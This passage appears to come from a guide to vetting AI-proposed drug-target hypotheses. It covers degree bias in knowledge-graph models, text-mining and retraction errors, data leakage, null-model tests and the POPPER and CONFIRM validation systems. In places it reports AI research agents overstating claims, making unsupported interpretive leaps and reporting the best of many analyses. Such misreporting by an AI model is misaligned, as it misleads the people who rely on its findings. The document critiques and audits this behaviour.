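Working at the drug company AstraZeneca, Bonner, Kirik and colleagues investigated this risk in *Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2021). They trained TransE on Hetionet and compared each gene's score for a disease with the gene's degree, the number of links it has of any kind. Genes with a higher degree scored better for all 137 diseases in the graph. The pattern was similar for breast cancer, which has 1,159 links, and for Fuchs endothelial dystrophy, an eye disease with 22. For the least-studied diseases, the model ranked many well-connected genes above genes whose link to the disease was in its training data.

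To measure accuracy, researchers usually hide some of the known links, train the model on the rest and check how high it ranks the hidden ones. Hits@10 is the share of hidden links that the model ranks in the top ten. Bonner and colleagues found a Hits@10 of 0.118 for genes with more than 1,000 links and 0.012 for genes with fewer than 200. On average, the right gene ranked about 301st in the first group and 4,354th in the second. Companies looking for novel targets are mostly interested in genes like those in the second group.

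A correlation doesn't prove that having many links causes a high rank, because genes that matter in many diseases may also attract more research. Bonner and colleagues therefore changed the graph and retrained the model. They added random links with no biological meaning to TRG, a gene that had one link and ranked as the least likely for both breast cancer and Fuchs dystrophy. TRG then ranked among the most likely genes for both diseases. Removing random links from top-ranked genes lowered their ranks, but removing only their links to diseases had relatively little effect.

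The gene UBC shows how misleading the rankings can be. It codes for ubiquitin, a small protein that helps cells break down other proteins. UBC has almost 10,000 links in Hetionet, nearly ten times as many as any other gene, but only one of them is to a disease. TransE ranked it in the top 100 for every disease in the graph, but it would probably be a poor target because a drug that interfered with it would disturb many vital processes. Bonner and colleagues redirected UBC's links to random entities of the same types, which destroyed the biological information in them. UBC's rank improved, perhaps because some of the new links led to other well-connected entities.

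UBC ranked much lower in another graph, OpenBioLink, where several genes have about as many links as it does. For the five diseases that Bonner and colleagues examined closely, it ranked between 232nd and 3,329th, down from between 23rd and 82nd. The choice of which data to include in a graph can therefore decide whether a gene reaches a company's shortlist.

The correlation between degree and score also appeared in four other models, in two other graphs and in tasks such as predicting which proteins a drug binds, though it was weaker in some of them. The evidence that links cause high ranks comes from only one model and a handful of diseases, because each change to the graph required about six hours of retraining.

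### What newer models have changed

Graph neural networks, a newer type of model, build each entity's embedding from those of its neighbours. *KG-bench*, a 2026 comparison of such networks for drug repurposing, describes one that reached an AUC of 0.82 with no information about drugs or diseases apart from the links. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random true pair above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Entities in the true pairs had an average of 58.2 links, compared with 14.7 for those in the false pairs, so the network could do well just by favouring well-connected entities.

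Overall accuracy figures can hide this problem. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) compares two models, RotatE and RNNLogic, on entities grouped by popularity. RotatE did better in most groups, but RNNLogic had the higher overall accuracy. An average over all test links gives popular entities the most weight, because they have the most links.

Larger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because little-studied genes have little data and few links. *Pharmacology Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reports that accuracy depended much more on the amount of data and the density of links than on model complexity.

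There is also evidence that models learn more than degree. Brière, Stosskopf and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the impact of data leakage*, shuffled the links between drugs and the diseases they treat, keeping the degree of every drug and disease the same. A model that relied only on degree should predict the shuffled links about as well as the real ones. The researchers measured accuracy by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a right answer in tenth place counts 0.1. RESCAL, the best model on the real links, scored 0.27 on those and 0.02 on the shuffled ones.

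The results on other graphs were less clear. A graph neural network's score on the BioKG graph fell only from 0.54 to 0.50 after the shuffle. Brière and colleagues suggest that shuffling may have preserved other patterns that the network could use.

These results are consistent with the AstraZeneca study. A ranking by degree alone gives every disease the same list, so it can't put the right drug near the top for each one. A model can do better than a degree ranking and still rank UBC far too high. The two teams also studied different links, mainly gene–disease links at AstraZeneca and drug–disease links in the later work. Brière and colleagues found that all their models were more accurate when the drug or disease had more than ten known treatment links.

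Some recent systems add a language model. *Large Language Models Meet Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Mechanistically Grounded Therapeutic Prioritization* (2026) describes DrugKLM, which combines scores from a graph with a language model's reasoning about the disease. It recovered more known treatments than either part alone, and more than TxGNN. A language model might well identify UBC as a bad target. But its training data come largely from the same literature as the graph, so its answers could also be biased towards much-studied genes.

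### When a high degree is informative

A well-connected gene's high rank is sometimes justified, because some genes do have many functions and contribute to many diseases. Bonner and colleagues accept that a gene with several known disease links is more likely to be involved in another disease than an uncharacterised gene. Ignoring degree completely would discard this information.

*The probability of edge existence due to node degree* (Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure how well degree, the number of links an entity has, predicts links by itself. The software picks two links at random, say A–B and C–D, and swaps their ends to make A–D and C–B. After many swaps the connections are random, but each entity still has as many links as before. The software repeats this to make many shuffled graphs, and the share that contain a particular link estimates how likely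 that link is from degree alone. The shuffled graphs are a null model, a simulation of what the data would look like if specific connections meant nothing.

There is also a quick approximation. If a gene has *u* links of the relevant type, a disease has *v*, and the graph has *m* in total, then

P = *uv* / √((*uv*)² + (*m* − *u* − *v* + 1)²)

If a graph has 10,000 gene–disease links and a disease has 50 of them, a gene with 100 links has about a 45% chance of being linked to that disease based on link counts alone, and a gene with five links has about a 2.5% chance. A model could rank the first gene above the second from these counts, so that ranking isn't evidence that it has learned anything about the disease.

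Degree, the number of links a node has, predicted missing links very well on the usual kind of test. Zietz and colleagues hid 30% of the links in each of 20 networks from Hetionet and predicted them from degree. The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the networks. When they used degrees from a protein network based partly on the literature to predict the results of systematic laboratory screens, the AUC fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing. For links between genes and the proteins that control them, it was 0.59.

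The most likely reason is that researchers keep returning to familiar proteins, so many of the hidden links in an ordinary test belong to those proteins. Screens miss some links too, and these two comparisons cover only two kinds of link. Still, they suggest that degree often reflects scientific attention more than biology. A vetter should use degree as a baseline and check how far a proposal's score exceeds what degree alone would predict.

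### Testing text-mined statements with a robot

Even a gene with few links may rank highly because some of them are false. Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, directly tested one kind of link, statements that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene. They used text-mining software to extract about 36,000 such statements from 12,260 papers on breast cancer, then selected 74 that seemed medically important and that they could test with available compounds.

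The researchers ran the experiments on Eve, a laboratory robot. Two teams worked months apart in the same laboratory, using similar methods and the same two breast cancer cell lines, MCF7 and MDA-MB-231. A statement counted as "repeatable" if at least one team found a statistically significant change in the gene's activity, in either direction, in at least one cell line. By that lenient standard, 43 of the 74 statements were repeatable.

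Only 22 statements, or 30%, also matched the direction in the original paper. Six of these held in the same cell line as the original. Four came from work in MCF7 cells but held in MDA-MB-231, and the other 12 came from work that used neither line. In most of the remaining 21 cases, the robot measured a change in the opposite direction. For example, resveratrol reduced the activity of the tumour-suppressing gene PTEN in both cell lines, although the paper had reported an increase.

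The 22 confirmations may be weaker than they look. Each statement had up to four chances to pass because two teams used two cell lines. Even if no drug had any effect, as many as 14 of the 74 statements could have passed at the usual 5% threshold. A change in a random direction would also match the paper half the time, so some of the matches are probably luck.

The failures aren't conclusive either. Eve tested every compound at one concentration for 24 hours, and at least one of the original papers found that a drug's effect changed direction with the dose. Cell lines with the same name can also differ between laboratories. The 30% therefore measures how often a statement held up under one simple set of conditions, and is weak evidence of how many of the original experiments were wrong.

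Misreading by the software explains little of the disagreement. Roper and colleagues checked the 43 repeatable statements against the papers by hand. They couldn't find four of them, and the software had the direction wrong in one more. These 43 had already passed the experiment, so they may not represent all the mined statements. But the check suggests that software can read a paper correctly and still produce a link that is false, or true only in another type of cell.

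### What a link leaves out

The software that read the breast cancer papers did not try to match each statement to a cell type. The manual check also found less obvious problems. The software had recorded drug effects that two papers described as "not significant". One statement came from a review article, and two referred to experiments in other papers. Another was about a variant of the protein p53, but the link listed only p53.

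Older text-mining systems often miss negation. *Identifying Novel Drug Indications through Automated Reasoning*, from 2012, describes a system whose gene–disease links were 93.6% accurate on short, prepared sentences. Half of its errors came from overlooking words such as "not", and another 28% from picking out the wrong gene or disease. Newer methods find many more links, but these are not always more accurate. *Enhancing the coverage of SemRep using a relation classification approach* describes a model that found about 77,500 relations SemRep had missed in 12,000 abstracts. The researchers checked a sample of 506 by hand and found that 67% were correct.

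Graph builders then simplify the links further. To keep their graph manageable, Mayers and colleagues merged "treats", "prevents", "disrupts" and "inhibits" into a single relation between drugs and diseases. They also merged several forms of allergic rhinitis into one disease. When a disease is missing from its graph, DrugKLM substitutes a broader one, so a question about melanoma of the skin returns results for melanoma in general.

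These simplifications are reasonable for finding candidates, since a model learns little from a relation that appears only a few times. They become a problem when a company treats a link as evidence for a target hypothesis, which must specify a direction and a group of patients. The company can find those details only in the original paper.

### Retracted papers and repeated findings

A knowledge graph can keep a link after the paper supporting it has been retracted. Ragueneau and colleagues searched Reactome's 39,806 references for retracted papers and found 62, of which 51 were unusable. They reviewed 90 reactions that relied on these papers, revised 66 and removed 18. They attribute the low numbers to Reactome's policy of citing a few authoritative papers and looking for independent support.

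Retracted papers are more common in some databases than in Reactome. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that in 2021, retracted articles made up about 1.3% of the articles in each of two databases of microRNAs, short molecules that regulate genes. That is roughly eight times the share in Reactome, but the comparison is imprecise because the checks took place years apart and microRNA research may have had more retractions than most fields. Both microRNA databases treated data from the retracted articles like any other data.

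Retractions are hard to find. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* notes that the Retraction Watch database, which also covers fields outside biomedicine, listed over 36,000 retractions when PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, marked about 13,000. Only 39% of retracted papers in emergency medicine carried a watermark. Retraction lists also omit fabricated papers that nobody has caught.

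Papers about prediction methods can be unreliable too. The notice *Retracted* (2024) withdrew a paper on predicting gene–disease links after the publisher, Hindawi, found signs of systematic manipulation of the publication process. The notice doesn't establish which of several possible signs applied to this paper, or whether the authors knew about the manipulation.

One finding can also enter a graph several times. *VitaGraph* describes this problem in DRKG, a large graph for drug repurposing, where the same interaction can appear under several relation names and the same entity under several identifiers. A vetter who counts links might then mistake one experiment for three pieces of evidence. Duplicate links also raise a gene's degree, which can improve its rank for unrelated diseases.

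Requiring two papers for each link helps only a little. Mayers and colleagues dropped links with fewer than two supporting papers, which removes some random reading errors. But a review and the experiment it cites would count as two papers, as would two papers from one laboratory about the same mice.

### Test answers in the training data

Duplicates also distort the accuracy figures that developers publish. For example, if the training data contains a reversed copy of a test link, the model trains on information about the test answer, which is called data leakage.

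Brière and colleagues measured the effect of leakage on ShepherdKG, a graph for rare diseases. The ComplEx model had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.46 with leakage and 0.30 without it. For links between similar diseases, some models' scores fell from as high as 0.6 to below 0.1 when leakage was removed, so nearly all of their apparent performance came from leakage. Graph neural networks lost very little overall.

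A test without duplicates is still unrealistic because its hidden links come from the same graph as the training data, and so from the same well-studied drugs and diseases. Brière and colleagues therefore tested models on 829 treatments for rare diseases from Orphanet, a separate database, after making sure that none of them remained in the training graph. RESCAL put the right answer in its top ten for 46% of the ordinary test links, but for only 3.1% of the Orphanet treatments. The graph neural networks also did very badly on the Orphanet treatments. The Orphanet drugs and diseases had fewer links, which probably explains part of the drop.

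A time-split test is closer to a company's real situation. Developers train the model on what was known up to a certain date and test it on later discoveries. Mayers and colleagues got an average AUC of 0.95 when they hid random treatments from their text-mined graph, but their best AUC was 0.797 when they used graphs from past years to predict treatments that regulators approved later. The method was the same, so most of the difference probably comes from the harder, more realistic test.

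Siu, Mudaliar and colleagues (2026), in *THBKG*, use a knowledge graph in which each piece of evidence has a date. For each target-disease pair that entered Phase 2, they rebuilt the graph using only evidence from before the year of entry, then predicted whether a Phase 3 trial would follow within three years. The best models' top ten pairs in each area of medicine progressed to Phase 3 at 4.3 to 4.5 times the rate of the rest. For a simpler model that used only direct evidence, the ratio was 2.65.

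The graph models helped most when no earlier evidence linked the target directly to the disease. They could still use indirect evidence, such as a successful trial in a related disease. But only 170 of the 7,193 test pairs had a target that was new to Phase 2. For these, the figure was about 1.2 for one graph model and 0.8 for the simpler one, a difference that could easily be chance. The study provides good evidence that graphs can extend what is known about familiar targets, but almost no evidence about new targets.

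Progress to Phase 3 also depends on a drug company's decision, and companies tend to prefer targets with a track record. Siu and colleagues warn that a model trained on such decisions may learn and reinforce the industry's habits.

### A procedure for checking a proposal

A hypothesis can fail the following checks and still be true. But a failed check removes a reason to believe it, so the company should move its estimate of how likely the hypothesis is back towards the base rate for a gene with no supporting evidence.

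1. **Trace each supporting link to its experiment.** Some systems can show which links contributed most to a score. Siu and colleagues did this for the gene IL17F in psoriatic arthritis and found that much of the support came from a positive trial in psoriasis, a related disease. That is useful evidence, but it is different from evidence about arthritis. Language-model agents can help with the search. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeepEvidence*, describe agents that search several graphs and keep a record of the links they use. They scored 68% on a set of target-identification questions, so a person still needs to open the papers. For each one, the vetter should write down the cells or species, the dose and the direction of the effect, and check whether the paper has been retracted.

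2. **Count independent sources.** Links that go back to the same dataset, patients or laboratory should count once, however many databases contain them. Suppose a proposal has 12 supporting links. If seven trace to one genetic study, three to reviews of that study and two to separate experiments in cells, it has three sources.

3. **Compare the gene's rank with two baselines.** The first is a ranking by degree alone, from the shuffled graphs or the formula above. The second is the gene's rank for diseases that have nothing to do with the one in question. A gene that ranks 40th for Parkinson's disease and typically 55th for everything else is probably another UBC. If it typically ranks 6,000th elsewhere, the model has found something specific to Parkinson's, which may or may not be true. The comparison diseases need to be unrelated, because a good target for one inflammatory disease may rightly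 rank high for several. A little-studied gene with a high rank deserves a closer look, since degree can't explain it.

4. **Remove the suspect links and rank again.** This means retraining the model, preferably several times, because ranks can shift by chance. It also needs a comparison in which the vetter removes the same number of random links from the same gene, since losing any links tends to lower a gene's rank. A much larger fall after removing the suspect links means that the proposal depended on them. If the rank hardly changes, either other evidence supports the gene or its degree does, and the baselines in step 3 can help to tell which.

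5. **Test the generator on later discoveries.** The developers should train it on data up to a cut-off date and report its accuracy on findings made after that date, with separate figures for little-studied genes. If the generator includes a language model, the test period also has to start after that model's training data end. Dates need checking as well. Siu and colleagues point out that some databases record when a finding was added, which can be years after its publication. A "later discovery" may then be an old result that the language model has already read.

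## Testing the claim on existing data before new experiments

A proposal can cite real, independent papers and still make a claim that they don't support. The next step is to test the claim on data that other researchers have collected, such as gene activity in cell lines, genetic differences in large populations or the outcomes of patients in earlier studies. An analyst can often do this in days, without laboratory work. The job is to repeat what the agent did and run the tests it left out.

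### Breaking a report into claims

An agent's report reads as a continuous argument, so the auditor has to list its individual claims. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that each discovery in a Kosmos report contains 25 claims, which rest on eight or nine separate analyses or literature searches. The auditor then sorts the claims by type, because each type needs a different check.

One Kosmos discovery concerns the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that Alzheimer's disease damages early. Kosmos analysed gene activity in mice of different ages and proposed that ageing neurons there lose flippases, enzymes that keep a molecule called phosphatidylserine on the inner side of the cell membrane. When the molecule is on the outer side, it acts as an "eat-me" signal that prompts microglia, the brain's immune cells, to remove the neuron.

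| Claim | Type | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Flippase genes become less active with age in these neurons | Data | Rerun the analysis, then try another dataset |
| Genes for engulfing cells become more active in microglia | Data | The same |
| Phosphatidylserine on the outside of a cell prompts microglia to engulf it | Literature | Open the cited paper |
| Losing flippases causes microglia to remove these neurons | Interpretation | Ask what else could explain the data |

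The claims about the data held up. Mitchener and colleagues found the same pattern in a second mouse dataset, though the changes were smaller, and a similar trend in human brain tissue. But these checks all measured gene activity, which can't show that phosphatidylserine reached the outside of the neurons or that microglia removed any of those neurons. A company that wanted to treat Alzheimer's by boosting flippases would be relying on both being true.

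Kosmos drew a similarly unsupported conclusion from data on the brains of cooled mice. Its estimates of how much various chemicals changed nearly matched a human team's. It then ruled out the explanation that the brain was making more of certain chemicals from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the dataset couldn't settle this question because it recorded amounts at a single moment, not rates of production.

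Such leaps seem to be common. In the accuracy test described earlier, experts confirmed more than 80% of Kosmos's statements about data and about the literature, but only 58% of its interpretations. The sample included only 19 interpretations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Overall accuracy was 79.4%, and at that rate a discovery with 25 claims would contain about five wrong ones. The auditor should therefore start with the claims the hypothesis depends on.

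The experts in this test did not see Kosmos's code or the papers it cited. They ran their own analyses and searches, then marked each statement as supported or refuted. This kept Kosmos's reasoning from influencing them, but it means that the 82.1% figure for literature statements measures whether a statement has support somewhere in the literature. The share of citations that support the sentence they accompany could be lower, so the auditor still needs to open each cited paper. When a statement was too unclear to judge, the developers clarified it and asked the expert again, which is help that a company reading a report does not have.

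Mitchener and colleagues say that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims and to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. It also invents unusual measures. If a claim depends on a measure nobody else uses, the auditor should check whether a standard measure gives the same result.

### Rerunning the analysis

Rerunning an agent's code only confirms that it produces the reported numbers. Writing new code that starts from the raw data is a better check, because an error in preparing the data will affect every later step. Preliminary runs of Kosmos gave different results depending on how scientists had prepared the data.

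Running the same agent again adds little evidence. To check one discovery, Mitchener and colleagues told their data-analysis agent what Kosmos had claimed and had it test the claim five times on the same dataset. All five runs supported it, but they shared a model, a dataset and a prompt that contained the expected answer, so they are closer to one independent check than to five.

The auditor also needs records of what the agent did. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "claim drift" for an unresolved mismatch between a claim and its sources, code or experiments. In three computing tasks, the paper's system had drift rates of 3.6% to 16.7%, lower than those of three other systems, mostly because it had fewer claims that nobody could verify. Google Research's *Science One Framework* includes an audit that reruns an AI-written paper's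 experiments and compares the scores with those in the text.

A company might want to give the rerun to a different agent. Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* tests whether agents can carry out the analysis for a whole biology study, given the raw data, a goal and a general plan. Software compares their results with the published study's. Average scores for the 13 models tested ranged from 0.00 to 0.48, with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol scoring highest. Newer models may do better, but if the two agents disagree, the one doing the rerun could easily be the one that made the mistake.

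Even competent analysts can get different results from the same data, because they have to choose which people to include and which factors to adjust for. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents data from the same US health survey. They asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D are less depressed and the other for evidence of no correlation. Both agents were told to use only defensible methods. The first found a small, statistically significant association (p = 0.0006), and the second found none (p = 0.855).

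The two results conflict less than they seem to. The first agent estimated that an extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D is associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower. The second agent's margin of error ran from 0.05 points lower to 0.06 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was less precise, but looking only at the p-values would lead to opposite conclusions.

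The obvious remedy is to fix the analysis before anyone sees the results. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, do this for brain imaging. A language model writes a plan, and the software locks it before reading any outcome data. Ordinary code then runs the analysis and applies five checks:

- The effect survives a statistical correction for every test the agent tried.
- The analysis adjusts for differences between scanners, scanning sites and software versions.
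- The sample is large enough to detect a modest effect.
- At least 60% of reasonable alternative analyses agree.
- The effect appears again in a separate group of people.

Wei and colleagues tested CONFIRM on 150 deliberately flawed claims. It accepted at most 3% of them, while other methods, including language models acting as judges, accepted 23% to 38%. The other methods did worst when the groups being compared came mostly from different scanning sites, so that a difference between scanners could look like a difference between brains. The language models accepted most claims of this kind, even though the evidence they were given included the link between site and group.

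The 3% figure makes CONFIRM look better than it is, because Wei and colleagues designed the flaws to violate the same requirements that CONFIRM checks. Claims from the literature allow a fairer comparison. The strictest version of CONFIRM and a language-model judge each accepted 41% of the claims that the literature supports. Of 19 claims that the literature doesn't support, CONFIRM accepted two and the judge accepted four.

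Gene data have a similar problem, called a batch effect. If a laboratory processed the diseased samples in one month and the healthy ones in another, the difference between them may come from the processing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that independent checks for such confounders are almost absent from agents' work. The auditor should therefore find out when and where each sample was processed, which a published table of results may not show.

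### Comparing a result with random genes

A gene's correlation with a disease may be real but unremarkable, because thousands of genes change their activity together and many can correlate with the same disease. To estimate how often this happens, the analyst builds a null model by repeating the test with random genes. The empirical p-value is the share of random genes that do at least as well as the proposed one.

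Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) explain in *Phantom Evidence* why this comparison matters so much for AI-generated claims. The strength of evidence depends on how much more often true claims pass than false ones, the same ratio used earlier to judge laboratory tests.

Suppose a true claim would produce a convincing result 90% of the time and a false one 2% of the time. A convincing result is then 45 times as likely if the claim is true, which is strong evidence. If an agent instead tries 20 independent analyses and reports the best, a false claim has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of producing at least one convincing result, and the ratio falls to about 3. Better writing or graphics can't raise it. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend measuring directly how often a false claim looks convincing, by running the entire procedure on data where the claim can't be true. The procedure has to include the step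 that selects the best result.

The auditor will probably have to supply the null model. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026), scientists judged AI-generated ideas based on their own recent papers. No model in the study spontaneously proposed null hypotheses, although humans did.

In *When AI Does Science* (2025), Nusrat and Nusrat used null models to test three hypotheses that Kosmos had generated about radiation. They rebuilt each analysis and compared it with thousands of random alternatives.

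| Kosmos's claim | Data | Result | Random alternatives that did as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts the response of the p53 system | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
| OGT activity predicts how strongly radiation represses a group of genes | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
| CDO1 activity predicts how strongly radiation induces another group | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% |
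| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 1.66% |
| The same twelve genes, by size of effect | 248 patients | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% |

The p53 system switches on protective genes when radiation damages DNA. Kosmos predicted that cells with more active repair genes before irradiation would respond differently from others. Nusrat and Nusrat averaged the activity of the five repair genes in each cell line, then correlated that average with the response of nine p53 target genes six hours after irradiation. About three-quarters of 10,000 random five-gene sets had a correlation at least as strong (p = 0.756).

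They call this hypothesis refuted, but "unsupported" would be more accurate. Four cell lines can be ranked in 24 orders, and 18 of those (75%) give a correlation of at least 0.40 in one direction or the other, almost exactly the rate among the random genes. Even a perfect correlation would have had a p-value of 0.083 on a standard rank test, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The dataset was too small to confirm the hypothesis or rule it out, and an auditor could have seen that before running any analysis.

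The second hypothesis concerned two genes in breast cancer cells. OGT did no better than many random genes (p = 0.341), but only 39 of 10,000 random genes matched CDO1 (p = 0.0039), which Nusrat and Nusrat describe as a well-supported discovery.

That p-value would be persuasive if Kosmos had chosen CDO1 before seeing the data. If it had effectively compared 200 unrelated genes and reported the best, there would be about a 54% chance that at least one did this well by luck. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that published research on metabolism and stress may have guided Kosmos towards CDO1, which would have narrowed the search. *Autonomous Research Agents* notes that a typical system keeps no record of the comparisons it discards, so the exact number of comparisons is hard to reconstruct for most agents.

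CDO1 could also predict the response without influencing it, in which case a drug against it might do nothing. This could happen if CDO1, like the genes it predicts, is especially active in basal-like cells, one type of breast cancer cell. Checking the correlation within each cell type would help test this, though 16 cell lines leave little data for each type.

The third hypothesis was that Kosmos's 12-gene score could predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. Its concordance index, the share of patient pairs that a score puts in the right order, was 0.613. Guessing gives 0.5, and about 98% of random 12-gene scores did worse than Kosmos's. The hazard ratio, the factor by which the risk rises for each extra point on the score, was 2.46. This was clearly significant on a standard test (p = 0.007), but more than a third of the random scores had an effect at least as large.

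Nusrat and Nusrat call the result ambiguous. They note that genes involved in cell division often predict how a cancer will develop, which is why many random gene sets pick up the same signal. The concordance index is probably the fairer measure because, unless the analyst first puts all the scores on the same scale, a random score that barely varies between patients can have a large hazard ratio per point and still separate them poorly.

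### Testing on data the agent has not used

Nusrat and Nusrat tested the hypotheses on the same datasets from which Kosmos had drawn them, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Reanalysis can expose a miscalculation or show that a pattern is unremarkable. But if the CDO1 correlation is a fluke of those 16 cell lines, analysing them again will reproduce it. Checking for this requires another set of breast cancer cells.

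In a study by Wei and colleagues, CONFIRM worked on its own to test 289 claims and accepted about a quarter, all of which had already held up in a second group of people. The researchers then tested the claims on data they had set aside, and the effect was again statistically significant and in the same direction for 63% of the accepted claims and 15% of the rejected ones. The checks were therefore informative, but more than a third of the claims that passed all of them did not replicate a second time.

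A company can get the same protection by withholding part of a dataset from the agent. The company should split the data by patient or by laboratory, so that samples from the same person don't end up in both parts.

Researchers can also use existing data to retest published claims. *Agent-Driven Validation of Oncology Therapeutic Targets*, a 2026 preprint, describes an agent that retested 31 claims about cancer targets. Such a claim is usually that a certain kind of tumour depends on a certain gene, so switching the gene off harms the tumour cells. The agent had one attempt at each claim, and an expert checked and scored its analysis. The preprint reports support for two of the 17 claims from retracted papers and nine of the 14 others.

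A gap this large between the pass rates would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The abstract describes it as 17-fold, but the rate for unretracted claims (64%) is about 5.5 times the rate for retracted ones (12%), and the ratio of the odds is 13.5. If retracted claims were always false and the others always true, passing would raise a hypothesis's chance of being right from 5% to about 22%.

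Retraction is an unreliable guide to whether a claim is true. Journals retract papers for misconduct as well as for wrong conclusions, and many claims in unretracted papers are false. The agent's language model may also have been trained on reports of the retractions or on later studies that confirmed a target. If the experts knew which papers had been retracted, that could have influenced their scores. A company could run a stronger test with its own unpublished successes and failures, which no model has been trained on.

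### Combining several tests with POPPER

A hypothesis usually has several consequences that existing data can test. Combining the results is difficult because an analyst who keeps testing will eventually find support by chance. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system of language-model agents that can keep testing while limiting the risk of a false positive.

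The test starts from a null hypothesis, such as "the gene ZAP70 does not regulate the immune signal interleukin-2". The user chooses α, the highest acceptable chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis.

1. One agent derives a consequence. If the null hypothesis is true, then some measurable effect should be absent from a certain dataset. The agent sees the names of the columns but not the data.
2. A language model checks whether the consequence really follows, and the system discards it if not.
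3. Another agent writes code to run the test and obtains a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value, a number that can't be negative and that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis.
5. The system multiplies the e-values so far. If the product reaches 1/α, it rejects the null hypothesis and counts the original hypothesis as supported. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a fixed limit.

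Suppose α is 0.05, so the threshold is 20, and three tests give valid e-values of 3, 4 and 2. The product is 3 after the first test, 12 after the second and 24 after the third, so POPPER rejects the null hypothesis even though the largest single e-value is only 4.

If the null hypothesis is true, each new e-value multiplies the running product by 1 or less on average, so the final product also averages at most 1. The final product can therefore be 20 or more in at most one case in 20, because any more such cases would be enough to push the average above 1. This holds even when the system decides after each test whether to continue.

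POPPER converts p-values with the formula

e = κ × *p*^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.05 gives an e-value of only 2.2, and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5, which halves the product. In the example above, the three e-values would correspond to p-values of about 0.028, 0.016 and 0.063.

Huang and colleagues show how this worked for ZAP70, with α at 0.1 and a threshold of 10:

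| Test | p-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Does ZAP70 activity rise and fall with that of the pathway's genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that alter ZAP70 activity also alter the pathway? | No result | – |
| Do rare variants in ZAP70 go with differences in immune traits? | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

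The final product is the same as if the third test had a p-value of 1. Leaving that test out would have doubled the product.

To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled the data so that no real relationships remained. POPPER wrongly supported 8.2% and 8.5% of the hypotheses in two sets about immune genes, within the 10% limit. It correctly supported 58% and 59% of the true hypotheses. Nine computational biologists who had doctorates or were working towards them had similar error rates on one of these sets but took almost ten times as long.

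POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, so its name and the word "falsification" can mislead readers. It can support the original hypothesis or fail to support it, but it never shows that the hypothesis is wrong. A company that wants to reject bad targets needs tests that a true hypothesis should pass and a false one should fail, with enough data that a true hypothesis is unlikely to fail by chance.

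### What breaks POPPER's guarantee

The mathematics assumes that each tested consequence follows from the null hypothesis, which is easy to get wrong, as in the second ZAP70 test. T cells use ZAP70 and also produce interleukin-2, so tissues with more T cells will have more of both, whether or not one regulates the other. The correlation can therefore be real even if the null hypothesis is true. When Huang and colleagues removed the relevance check, false positives rose to 34% and 30% in the immune-gene sets. The check is imperfect, though, and rated 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly relevant, while human raters gave that rating to 77%.

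Bad p-values cause the same problem. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a weaker model, POPPER wrongly supported 78% of the shuffled hypotheses in one set. Misread p-values were the most common cause of failure overall, at 36%. Made-up facts caused under 1% of failures, so checking only for invented citations would miss most of the errors.

The guarantee also requires that the agents have not already learned the results. Hiding the data from the agent that designs the tests helps, but POPPER uses well-known public databases, and a language model may have been trained on papers about what they contain. This could bias it toward tests that are likely to succeed. Two tests on the same patients can also share a chance pattern, and the second e-value may then not be valid given the first.

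Users can also invalidate the guarantee by dropping an unfavourable test or restarting until a run succeeds, although they may stop when the product reaches the threshold. The false-positive limit applies to each hypothesis separately, so a company that tests 1,000 false hypotheses at α = 0.05 could see up to 50 pass on average. This matters a great deal when a generator produces long lists.

The measured error rates probably understate the risk with real data. Shuffling removes misleading correlations like the T-cell one along with every other pattern, so the rates show how often POPPER reports a finding from noise but not how often it treats a correlation as a cause. Fa and Culjak add that POPPER has so far only reanalysed existing data, and argue that the same effort should go into designing experiments that could distinguish between rival explanations.

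### Agents that argue against a target

*TRIAGE* (Xing, 2026) describes one agent that nominates drug targets and two that challenge them. One challenger retrieves evidence, and the other uses computer models to predict what would happen if a drug changed the target's activity. The aim is to remove false positives before a company spends money on chemistry and trials.

This division of labour makes sense, since an agent asked to build a case for a target has little reason to report evidence against it. But the challengers may miss the same things as the agent they challenge. An objection can also be well written but still wrong, so the auditor should trace it to its source, just like a claim in the target's favour.

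Xing evaluates TRIAGE on past clinical trial outcomes and public databases. Past trials can show whether the system would have rejected targets that later failed, provided that its language model and searches use only what was known before each trial. Some trials will have failed because of poor design, and the system would then get credit for rejecting a valid target.

Overall accuracy would be a poor measure. More than 90% of drug candidates fail in trials, so a system that rejected every target would be right more than 90% of the time but useless. A good test would report both how many failures the system caught and how many successful targets it rejected.

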